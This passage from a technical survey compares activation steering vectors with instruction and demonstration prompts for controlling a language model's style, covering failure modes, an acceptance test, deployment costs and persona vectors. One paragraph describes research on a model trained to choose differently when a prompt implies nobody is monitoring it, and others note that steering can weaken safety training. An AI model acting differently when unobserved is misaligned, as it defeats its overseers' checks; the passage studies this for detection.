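Some methods fall between using one direction and learning a full mixing rule. In *Latent Harness*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) trained a shift at every layer that can combine eight directions, depending on the activation. Their instructions described ways of working, such as breaking a problem into numbered steps. Of 49 combinations of instruction, model and task, they kept the ten in which the instruction clearly helped. In eight of these, the shift recovered at least half of the instruction's gain.

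On a Python programming test, Qwen3-4B solved 4% of problems without help, 40–47% with an instruction, and 66–69% with a shift trained on its successful prompted answers. The low score without help suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a usable format. Training on successful answers would also correct this problem.

To check what the shift had learned, Li and colleagues trained an add-on of the same size on reference answers, without any prompted examples. This add-on also raised accuracy, but countable signs of the instructed behaviour, such as the number of steps, stayed at their original level. A style vector needs a similar check, because a better overall score could come from improved formatting or fluency.

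### From instructions to demonstrations

The vectors in these studies imitate instructions, although the subtraction works for any prompt. To imitate demonstrations of an author's style, a user could put the three abstracts in the prompt and have the model write abstracts for many other outlines. The user could then discard outputs that miss the style or copy the samples, and train a vector on the rest. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test this. It may be harder than imitating an instruction, because demonstrations supply particular words and phrases, and different ones become relevant as the text goes on. Zhu and Zhu's analysis of attention also suggests that one fixed shift matches a long prompt less well than a short one.

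The best evidence that a trained vector can match demonstrations comes from tasks with short answers. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make the correct answer more likely and added it to the last token of a prompt without demonstrations. They used seven datasets, including opposites, capital cities and the sentiment of film reviews. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector matched or beat a prompt with eight demonstrations when they added it in the early layers. It also beat Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and Todd and colleagues' function vectors at every layer. Adding a trained vector to the prompt with eight demonstrations could raise accuracy further.

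However, Yang and colleagues trained on correct answers, not on the model's responses to demonstrations. Their result shows that one vector can be as useful as eight demonstrations for such tasks, but not that training on those responses would produce that vector, or that one vector would work as well for a page of prose.

### Learning from a few dozen examples

*COLD-Steer*, by Sharma and Trivedi (2026), estimates what training on a few examples would do to the activations, without keeping any new weights. Suppose θ stands for the model's weights and g for the sum of the gradients over N examples, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest. For a new prompt x, the more effective of its two versions adds the shift

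shift(x) = −η/(εN) × [a(x; θ + εg) − a(x; θ)]

The software runs the prompt once with the original weights and once with very slightly changed ones (ε is 0.000001), then scales up the difference to get the shift. The minus sign points the shift towards lower error, and η sets its strength. The shift depends on the prompt, unlike an ordinary steering vector.

Sharma and Trivedi tested the method on the seven behaviours that Rimsky and colleagues had used. With 50 paired examples, Llama-2-7B-chat chose the wanted answer 84% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the mean difference and 62% without steering. A prompt with ten demonstrations, used because 50 would not fit, scored 56%. This was a weak comparison, since the prompt did worse than no examples.

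The gains were much smaller in written answers. A language model rated how well the answers showed the behaviour, and the average rating rose by about 0.6 points out of 10 for the chat model and 0.1 for the version without chat training. That test did not include a demonstration prompt. The examples were multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain the weak transfer to open-ended writing.

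The method was only slightly faster than the prompt with ten demonstrations. It took 3.6 times as long as the unsteered model, while the prompt took 4.2 times as long. The method can also need extra memory to store a gradient for every weight in the model.

### Trained vectors that act only on the prompt

A trained vector can also act only on the prompt's tokens, not the generated ones. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao and colleagues trained the vector's direction and strength together, so they didn't need to search over λ afterwards. Their vector changes only the first two and last two prompt tokens in the Qwen model, and a similarly small number in the Gemma models.

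On AxBench, the best version of the vector scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B. The instruction prompt scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060, so the vector scored higher on two of the three models. On all three, it also scored higher than trained vectors that steered every token.

The shorter intervention harmed other abilities much less. The table shows the model's accuracy on school maths problems while it was supposed to include a concept in its answers.

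| Model | No steering | Instruction | Vector on every token | Vector on a few prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.9% | 79.2% |

The instruction preserved accuracy best. It also controlled the output best in this test, where prompts were about 1,000 tokens long. Its combined score for concept, relevance and fluency was 1.03, 1.33 and 1.47 on the three models, compared with 0.39, 0.58 and 1.08 for the vector applied to a few prompt tokens. On the two smaller models, the vector applied to every token did better than that, scoring 0.70 and 0.75. Steering only a few tokens can evidently lose its effect in a long context, especially on a small model.

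Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for every token doesn't work well when applied unchanged to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ. Zhu and Zhu still got good results with ordinary mean-difference vectors on a single token, but they retuned the strength for each span.

### What training costs

Unlike averaging activations, training a vector requires computing gradients through the model for many examples and choosing a learning rate and an objective. The best objective can vary by task, as it did between personality and format.

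The amount of training data varies widely. Heyman and Vandeputte started with 2,000 answers per personality trait, but used 72 examples per concept on AxBench and sometimes only 20 for a format instruction. For personality, the mean difference was also computed from prompted answers, so training mostly required extra computation rather than extra data. For an author with three known abstracts, generating and checking enough successful imitations could be most of the work. If the prompt rarely produces a good imitation, there will be few examples to train on.

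The trained add-on is still small. For a model the size of Qwen3-4B, each style takes about 184,000 numbers with vectors of varying strength at every layer, about 92,000 with constant vectors at every layer, and 2,560 with a single vector. Constant vectors nearly tied with varying-strength ones on personality, so they are a reasonable first choice for tone. The case for varying the strength is stronger for format rules.

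## How steering fails and how to detect it

Some steering failures are obvious, such as the repetitive or garbled text that a high λ produces. Others can go unnoticed because the steered text still reads well and the average style score still rises. A user can find these only by checking individual inputs, trying new kinds of prompts and testing abilities unrelated to style.

### The vector has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs

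Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave the first detailed account of how steering varies between inputs. They computed mean-difference vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and opinions, on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they used seven values of λ, measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour at each value, and fitted a line to the results. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that the vector weakened the preference it was supposed to strengthen.

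In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 36 behaviours with Llama-2-7B. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer. Random sampling can't explain the result, because the researchers compared the model's scores for the two possible answers and did not sample any text.

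Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. The wanted answer was "A" in half of their examples and "B" in the other half, yet some vectors worked better when it was "A" and others when it was "B". A style vector could likewise work on letters but not on reports, even if its examples included equal numbers of both.

Steering can also fail because the activation differences of the contrast pairs point in different directions. Suppose three pairs of plain and styled texts have differences of (4, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, 0). The mean difference is (1, 1), and its cosine similarities to the three differences are 0.86, 0.95 and −0.71. Adding the mean to the activation of the third plain text increases its distance from the activation of the styled text from 2 to 3.2.

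Braun and colleagues found that steering had a larger effect, and moved fewer inputs the wrong way, when a behaviour's pair differences pointed in similar directions. The same was true when the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the vector. Users can check both conditions with activations they have already recorded. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, suggests that steering works poorly for some behaviours because no single direction represents them well.

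Vectors computed from different random draws of 5 to 30 examples varied widely in direction, while those computed from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. A user can therefore check whether they have enough examples by splitting them in half and comparing the vectors computed from each half. Low similarity is a warning, but the vectors may still work. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and these performed about equally well although some were nearly at right angles to each other.

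If the pairs are inconsistent, the user could add examples, or sort the pairs into more uniform groups and compute a vector for each group. Braun and colleagues did not test sorting, so the new vectors would need the same checks.

### The method fails on another model

A method that works on one model may also fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They used 11 word tasks, such as opposites, past tenses and translation, and compared each vector with a prompt containing five demonstrations. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector reached a given fraction of the demonstrations' accuracy.

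| Vector | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even with the best settings, about a quarter of the combinations were less than half as accurate as the demonstrations. Some models needed far more attention heads than the original method uses. The function vector for one Mistral model, for example, had no effect on naming capitals until it included 128 heads. Tuning therefore solves part of the problem, but the user has to repeat it for each model.

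These percentages count models and tasks, so they aren't comparable with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. The study also didn't test style vectors. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy to steer on both of their models, with a correlation of 0.77. How well mean-difference vectors work may therefore depend less on the model, but two models are too few to establish this.

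### The vector stops working on prompts unlike its examples

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to their test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones, with correlations of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

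Steering can also weaken when the topic changes. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Raj computed vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 tests, but it was clearly different from zero in only nine. When a vector had clearly worked on its original topic, it typically kept a little under half its effect on the new one.

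Moving from multiple-choice questions to written answers caused a different problem. Raj had a language model rate answers to 24 open prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, then averaged the ratings over four models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Made-up facts | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

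Raj could steer only sycophancy in both directions. Made-up facts increased whichever way Raj steered, although the same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions. A style vector therefore needs testing on the kind of text it is meant to produce.

In other cases, the vector keeps its effect on new prompts but does more damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, computed vectors for named concepts from English texts and tested them on prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. Concept and relevance scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column shows how much of the gain in the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency remained when the prompts changed language.

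| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other languages | Relevance loss: English | Relevance loss: other languages | Combined gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Trained vectors at all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Steering with the mean difference introduced the concept equally well in every language, but the model's answers drifted much further from the question in the four new languages. Someone who measured only whether the concept appeared would have missed this. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors transferred much better, so training is a possible remedy where enough examples exist.

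### Vectors from a single example

A vector can sometimes generalise from a single example. Researchers optimised vectors, each on one prompt, for a model that had learned to choose differently between two actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Adding the best vector changed the model's choice on 93% of one type of test prompt, and subtracting it changed the choice on 83% of the other type.

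This vector was chosen by its test results, so the figures are biased upward. How well a vector worked depended on the example it was computed from, and vectors from different examples had very low cosine similarities to each other. In another experiment, checking a few outputs on separate prompts seemed to help find a vector that worked.

The same researchers found that a vector can remove the words that signal a behaviour without removing the behaviour. When an answer by Gemma-2-2B begins with a false statement, the model tends to write something like "Just kidding!" and then give the correct fact. The single-example vectors and an ordinary mean difference both removed the phrase from every continuation, but the model still switched to the correct fact. Counting a few marker words is therefore a weak test of whether a style has changed.

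### Knowledge, reasoning or relevance declines

Steering shifts activations that the model also uses for other tasks, so changing its tone can make its answers less accurate. The loss varies greatly between styles. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama-8B with sparse autoencoder features, and its accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 66.1% to 60.8% for a concise style, 32.2% for a humorous one and 24.7% for an educational one. Random guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%.

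Raj tested whether choosing the strength carefully prevents such losses. For seven behaviours on four models, Raj steered in both directions, which gave 56 cases, and proceeded as follows:

1. Choose the layer by its effect on the behaviour.
2. Choose the strength with the largest effect that keeps the loss on each of three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, science questions and everyday situations.
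3. Test the chosen setting on new questions without changing it.

With benchmark loss limited to 1 point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable steering strength, and only nine of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and benchmark tests on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 cases passed, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 passed. A setting passed only if there was enough evidence that the loss was within the limit, so some failures may reflect uncertainty more than lost ability.

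The selected settings also harmed abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Still, the average drop is a good reason to test the abilities an application needs, even if a general benchmark shows little change.

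Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, measuring relevance, fluency, knowledge, maths, bias and several other side effects. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than an instruction written by a language model also caused more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally did more damage, and methods without training had worse trade-offs than trained ones. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the results don't show whether demonstrations would cause as little harm as the instruction did.

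*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the model's scores on knowledge tests change little.

Lowering λ is the simplest remedy for lost ability. Steering fewer tokens can also help, as it did in Bao and colleagues' maths tests. Another option is to steer only the tokens that seem to need it, but this depends on identifying them correctly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method that steers tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, the method largely preserved ability when steering towards compassion. But when steering towards honesty, it cut the MMLU score by 16 points because neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side.

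### Two vectors interfere

Two vectors that work separately can weaken each other when added together. In *ORBIT* (2026), Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B. If both have length 1, the shift in the concise direction after adding both is

1 + (−0.45) = 0.55

The expert direction also gets only 55% of its intended shift. To get the full shift in both directions, the user would have to multiply each vector by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The combined shift would then be 1.9 times as long as a single original vector, which increases the risk of damaged text.

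Unequal vector lengths make this cancellation worse. If the expert vector were three times as long as the concise one, the shift in the concise direction would be 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, and the model might become less concise than without steering. Vectors that point in similar directions strengthen each other instead. The casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46, so adding both at full strength would shift the model 1.46 times as far as intended in each direction.

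Ghasemi and colleagues steered three models towards every combination of one, two or three tones from a set of five. A language model rated each tone from 0 to 10. The table shows the geometric mean of the changes, with a minus sign if any of the chosen tones failed to improve.

| Model | Added vectors: one tone | Two | Three | Rotation: one tone | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
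| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

On every model, adding the vectors for three tones failed to improve at least one of them. This failure didn't show in the average rating. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 5.16 to 5.74, slightly above the 5.65 for the researchers' own method.

That method, ORBIT, collects the directions for all the chosen tones and rotates only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace they span. It doesn't change a token's activation if it already points towards every tone. ORBIT did better with two and three tones, but its gains also shrank quickly.

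Vectors can also work together if they are nearly at right angles and each is added at the layer where it works best. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined vectors for output language and conciseness on four models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The combination became less reliable at later layers, where the two vectors were more similar. One answer they present as a success, a very short German reply to an English question about vaccines, contains several grammatical errors. Their measures covered language, length and relevance, so they could miss such errors.

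Before combining vectors, a user can compute the cosine similarity of every pair and compare the vectors' lengths. Each attribute of the output should then be scored separately, first with only its own vector applied and then with all the vectors applied. If an attribute disappears when the vectors are combined, it may be safer to request it in the prompt and use vectors only for the others.

### Demonstrations are fragile too

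Each of these problems also occurs with demonstrations, in a different form. For instance, when Wang and colleagues imitated authors' writing styles, which samples they used mattered more than how many.

The order of demonstrations in a prompt can matter because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Swapping two demonstrations therefore changes the activations of both, whereas a vector computed as a mean difference doesn't depend on the order of its texts. Averaging results over many sequences hides this sensitivity, just as averaging over inputs hides the ones on which a vector fails. For example, the curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to averages over sequences don't show how an unfavorable sequence would perform. Three demonstrations have only six possible orders, so a user can test them all.

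Demonstrations also convey a format, which is probably why even shuffled ones helped in the experiments by Todd and colleagues. So if all the demonstrations share a layout feature, such as a heading, it may appear in the output even when the user doesn't want it.

Wording matters for instructions as well. On Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues compared instructions written by a language model with one fixed template. With the template, the concept's strength rose by 0.77 rather than 0.96, and relevance fell by 0.30 rather than 0.11.

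Prompting for one style can also change others. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that asking for a friendly style made six of eight models seem less professional in everyday conversations. The paper tested four remedies, including steering. Correcting the unwanted change often weakened the style the user had asked for.

A model can also copy from demonstrations in the prompt, a risk that a vector largely avoids. Near a crossover point, adding one example can change the output abruptly, so a prompt that works with four examples needs retesting with five.

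### An acceptance test

The following test checks a vector after tuning, with the layers, duration and λ already fixed. The user should set the pass marks before seeing any results.

1. **Spread across inputs.** Generate several replies to each of at least 100 prompts, with and without the vector, and plot the change in style score for every prompt. Do the same for two sets of unsteered replies. Random sampling alone will move many prompts the wrong way, so only a difference between the two plots is evidence about the vector.
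2. **Unfamiliar prompts.** Repeat this on topics, formats and lengths that were missing from the examples, and in any other language the model will have to use. Score relevance as well as style.
3. **Capability.** Choose a benchmark close to the intended use that played no part in tuning. With 64 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 12 points, while with 1,500 it is about 2.5.
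4. **Random vectors.** Replace the vector with several random ones of equal length at the same layers and λ. In Raj's experiments, the real vectors raised the probability of the wanted answer by 12.4 points on average, while random ones had almost no effect. Vectors made from the same pairs with randomly swapped labels are a stricter control. The real vector clearly beat its random controls in 96% of settings, but the swapped ones in only 72%. For an author's style, add a vector from another author.
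5. **Demonstrations.** Put the same examples in a prompt, including any outlines or neutral versions used to compute the vector. Try several orders, allow as much tuning as the vector had, and score both methods on the same prompts for style, relevance and copied wording.

If the vector fails and the user changes its settings, the next test needs new prompts.

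## Choosing a method for controlling a deployed model's output

Besides a method's style score, whoever runs a deployed model needs to know who can apply the method, what each request costs, how finely they can adjust the effect, whether others can read the change, and how long it lasts.

| | Instruction prompt | Demonstrations | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text entry | Text entry | Activations | Weights, or a provider's training service |
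| Setting up | Write a few sentences | Collect a few samples | Collect contrasting texts, compute, then tune | Collect training data, then train |
| Cost per request | Dozens of extra tokens | Hundreds or thousands of extra tokens | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Adjusting the strength | Reword it | Add, remove or replace samples | Change λ | Train again |
| Readable as text | Yes | Yes | No | No, though the training data may be |
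| How long it lasts | While it is in the context | While they are in the context | While the software adds it | Until someone replaces the weights |

Changing the number of demonstrations in the prompt gives coarse control over a model's output. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports tests with 0 to 16 demonstrations. The first few often gave most of the gain for broad targets, but with narrow targets, adding demonstrations usually helped less and sometimes hurt.

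λ is a finer control, but only for some traits. In *PERSONA*, the expression of a trait rose steadily with λ unless the model already showed the trait strongly, as with dependability. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, mapped this for 53 traits on two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was "steerable" if it started lower and gained at least 10. Of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, 16 were steerable on Qwen but only seven on gpt-oss. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because gpt-oss-20b judged both models' answers, including its own. Still, a slider that works on one model may do little on the next.

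### Steering as a form of adaptation

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering is a way of adapting a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning. They define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, whether it acts on weights, input or activations. They rate methods on eight criteria, giving a plus for a quality that studies commonly demonstrate, a zero where the evidence is mixed or thin, and a minus for a known limitation.

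| Criterion | Prompts, including demonstrations | Vectors from activation differences | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + |
| Generalisation | 0 | 0 | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | + | − |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | − |
| Data efficiency | + | + | − |
| Composability | + | 0 | − |
| Usability | + | 0 | − |
| Reversibility | + | + | − |

Vectors rate higher than prompts on only two criteria, reliability and specificity, and the evidence for both ratings is weak. The definition of reliability includes stable behaviour when the input varies, but Braun and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs. Tan and colleagues found similar reversals, many of them on questions of the same kind as the vector's examples, but Ostermann and colleagues cite these findings only under generalisation.

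For specificity, Ostermann and colleagues cite a fall of 2–4% on the MMLU knowledge test. However, Yang and colleagues found that steering that had a stronger effect than an instruction also had more side effects. If vectors scored zero on both criteria, they would have no advantage over prompts on any of the eight. Ostermann and colleagues based the ratings on earlier papers rather than new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

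A steering vector can still affect a conversation after the software stops adding it, because the steered replies stay in the context and later tokens attend to them. The same is true of deleted demonstrations, so fully reversing either method requires a new conversation.

The paper recommends fine-tuning for global and lasting changes, prompting for quick and exploratory ones, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on the context. This doesn't settle the choice between a vector and demonstrations, because demonstrations in a prompt are temporary too. The two methods differ more in access, readability and memory use. The paper counts memory under its compute efficiency criterion, where both methods get a plus, and none of its criteria specifically covers access or readability.

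### Memory and computation

During generation, the software stores each token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache. Qwen3-4B, the model from the experiment with scientific abstracts, has 36 layers, each with eight key-value heads of width 128. At two bytes per number, one token takes

36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

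Demonstrations of 750 tokens therefore occupy about 111 MB. A vector of width 2,560 at three layers takes

3 × 2,560 × 2 bytes = 15,360 bytes

or about 15 KB, which is 7,200 times less.

For a single user, the difference in memory hardly matters, since the model's weights take up about 8 GB. With 100 simultaneous users who each have their own samples, the demonstrations need 11 GB and the vectors 1.5 MB. But if all 100 use the same samples at the start of the prompt, the software can compute the demonstrations' keys and values once and share them, because tokens attend only to earlier tokens and so nothing a user writes afterward changes them. Memory is therefore a good reason to choose vectors for personal styles, but a poor one for a single house style.

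A short prompt also adds little computation. According to the table in *On representation steering*, a 400-token prompt adds 1.56% to the computation needed to generate a token when the whole context has 512 tokens, 0.24% at 4,096 tokens and 0.06% at 16,384. The formula in the same post gives about 0.11% at all three lengths, so the exact figures are doubtful.

The formula also includes only one key and one value of width 64 per layer, which is too few for most models. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 32 query heads of width 128. Attending to 750 extra tokens in this model adds about 0.44 billion operations to the roughly 8 billion needed for each generated token, an increase of 5 or 6%. Initially processing the demonstrations takes about as much computation as generating 750 tokens, although the model can process them all at once. With a shared cache, later requests can skip this step.

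### Who controls a steered model

Normally only the provider of a hosted model can set a vector, while anyone running an open model can set one themselves. The vector isn't part of the prompt, so a saved conversation doesn't show whether its strength, λ, was 0 or 2. Someone who has the vector file still can't tell what style it produces by reading its 2,560 numbers.

Anyone who can see a prompt can read its demonstrations, and can delete or replace them if they can also edit the prompt. Users can't always do either, because a company can hide its own part of the prompt. They can inspect the company's demonstrations or steering vectors only if the company discloses them. People can read disclosed demonstrations directly, but they have to run the model with a disclosed vector to find out what the vector does.

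A useful audit record would contain the vector, the texts it was computed from, the exact model version, the layers and tokens it acts on, and the value of λ for each reply. An auditor could then run the same prompts with and without the vector. The source texts alone aren't enough, because a vector can encode unintended features of them, such as the food in Konen and colleagues' restaurant reviews. Comparing the vector with known ones may not help either, because Popp and colleagues found that nearly unrelated vectors gave similar style scores.

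λ belongs in the record because software can change it from one reply to the next. Ostermann and colleagues warn that this complicates attribution and accountability. A provider could, for example, make replies warmer for some customers than for others, and the prompts would look identical.

### When the user asks for something else

The software adds a fixed vector whatever the user writes. If a company uses one to steer its model towards a cheerful tone, the vector still applies when a user who has just lost a relative asks for a plain tone. An instruction prompt can include an exception for such requests.

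The outcome then depends on which influence is stronger. Enough demonstrations from the user can outweigh a vector, according to the formula from Bigelow and colleagues. The company can't set the balance in advance, because it doesn't know what the user will put in the prompt.

A provider sometimes wants a vector to override users' prompts. *On representation steering* reports that vectors trained to suppress a concept withstood prompts designed to get around the restriction, while instructions to suppress it did not. This resistance is useful for a safety rule, but users may be unable to opt out of a style unless the provider lets them set λ to zero.

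A user can also ask the model to play a character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) describes recomputing trait vectors while prompts gave a model different personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness varied with the persona, and these differences corresponded to differences in the vectors' steering effects. A vector computed from a model's default character may therefore work less well once a user changes that character, so the acceptance test should include role-play if users are likely to try it.

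### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are mean-difference vectors for character traits, and computing one requires only a description of the trait, with no collected examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the procedure:

1. Give a strong language model the trait's name and a short description. It writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it.
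2. Have the target model answer questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Compute the mean difference between the answers that show the trait and those that suppress it, averaging over the tokens of each answer.
4. Do this at several layers and keep the vector that steers most strongly.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used five pairs of prompts and 40 questions to generate 400 answers per trait, then dropped those that a judge model flagged as not fitting. Producing a vector this way takes fairly little compute, but Zeng and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours per trait to test all their layers and strengths.

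The procedure fails if the model won't write the positive examples. gpt-oss-20b refused to produce answers for the trait "evil", so there were no positive examples to average. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector on a fine-tuned variant of the model and found that it also worked on the original.

### Measuring a drift in character

A persona vector can also measure a model's character without changing it. The measurement is the length of the activation's component along the vector:

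score = (a · v) / length of v

The score a · v / ‖v‖ is the projection of a, the activation at the last token of the prompt, onto the trait's vector v. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this score predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, before the model generates any of it. In an invented example with v = (3, 4), the activation (1, 2) scores 11/5 = 2.2. If a new system prompt changes the activation to (4, 3), the score rises to 24/5 = 4.8, a drift of 2.6 towards the trait.

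The calculation is the same whether the prompt contains instructions or demonstrations. To measure the effect of adding demonstrations, a user could keep the final question fixed, add the examples one at a time and plot the score. Behaviour can change suddenly near a crossover point, and the plot may show that the prompt is approaching one when a single test of the finished prompt would not. The user could run neutral examples of the same length and format as a control, because extra text can move the activation for reasons unrelated to the trait.

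Karny and colleagues turned such scores into a display for people designing emotional-support chatbots. It predicts a chatbot's character as soon as someone has written its system prompt. For 11 of 15 traits, users' expectations differed systematically from the scores. Reading a prompt may therefore not be enough to predict its effect, which weakens one argument for demonstrations. But the study compared users' expectations with scores computed from activations, not with the chatbots' replies, so it doesn't show that the scores were right. The display didn't change how users revised their prompts, but it did increase their trust, which would be a problem if its predictions were wrong.

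A model's character can also drift during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 275 roles, such as editor and jester, on three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They subtracted the mean of these vectors from the mean activation of the model's default character to get an axis. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the default end of the axis. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from that end, sometimes towards harmful replies.

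To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis. If u is the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

new activation = a + max(0, τ − a · u) × u

With τ = 5, an activation that scores 6 stays the same, while one that scores 3 has 2u added to bring it to 5. Lu and colleagues report that the method reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' abilities. The same rule could keep a style above a minimum without changing sentences that already meet it, though they did not test this.

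### Persona vectors during training

Fine-tuning on new data can give a model an unwanted trait along with the intended knowledge. Preventative steering adds the vector for that trait to the model's activations during training and stops adding it afterwards. Because the vector already moves the activations towards the trait, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the data.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made up more answers to other questions. Steering against this tendency after training brought made-up answers back to their original level but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. With preventative steering, which is applied during training, accuracy was 79% at the same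 level of made-up answers.

A prompt can do a similar job through inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples and removes it after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using training data full of malicious advice. On a 100-point scale for the trait "evil", the model scored 91.7 without protection, 33.3 with the vector and 31.6 with prompts drawn from a set of three. The vector was much better at removing a trait that the model already had, lowering the score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while the set of prompts lowered it by 0.7.

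Both methods also interfered with a harmless style. When Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters, the unprotected model's output was 99.4% capitals, compared with 50.8% with the vector and 54.8% with the prompts. Stronger settings protected the model almost completely but also blocked the capitals.

General tests of ability can miss side effects on safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used a vector for made-up answers while training Qwen2.5-7B. At the highest strength, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Much of this drop may only have reversed damage from the training data. With a sycophancy vector on Llama-3.1-8B, the same measure rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, although another safety benchmark improved. These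 figures come from single runs, but they are a good reason to run several safety tests, even when the vector is absent from the finished model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes using persona vectors to screen training data. A training answer that lies much further along a persona vector than the model's own answer is likely to push the model towards the trait, so a developer can remove it before training.

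### What laboratories report

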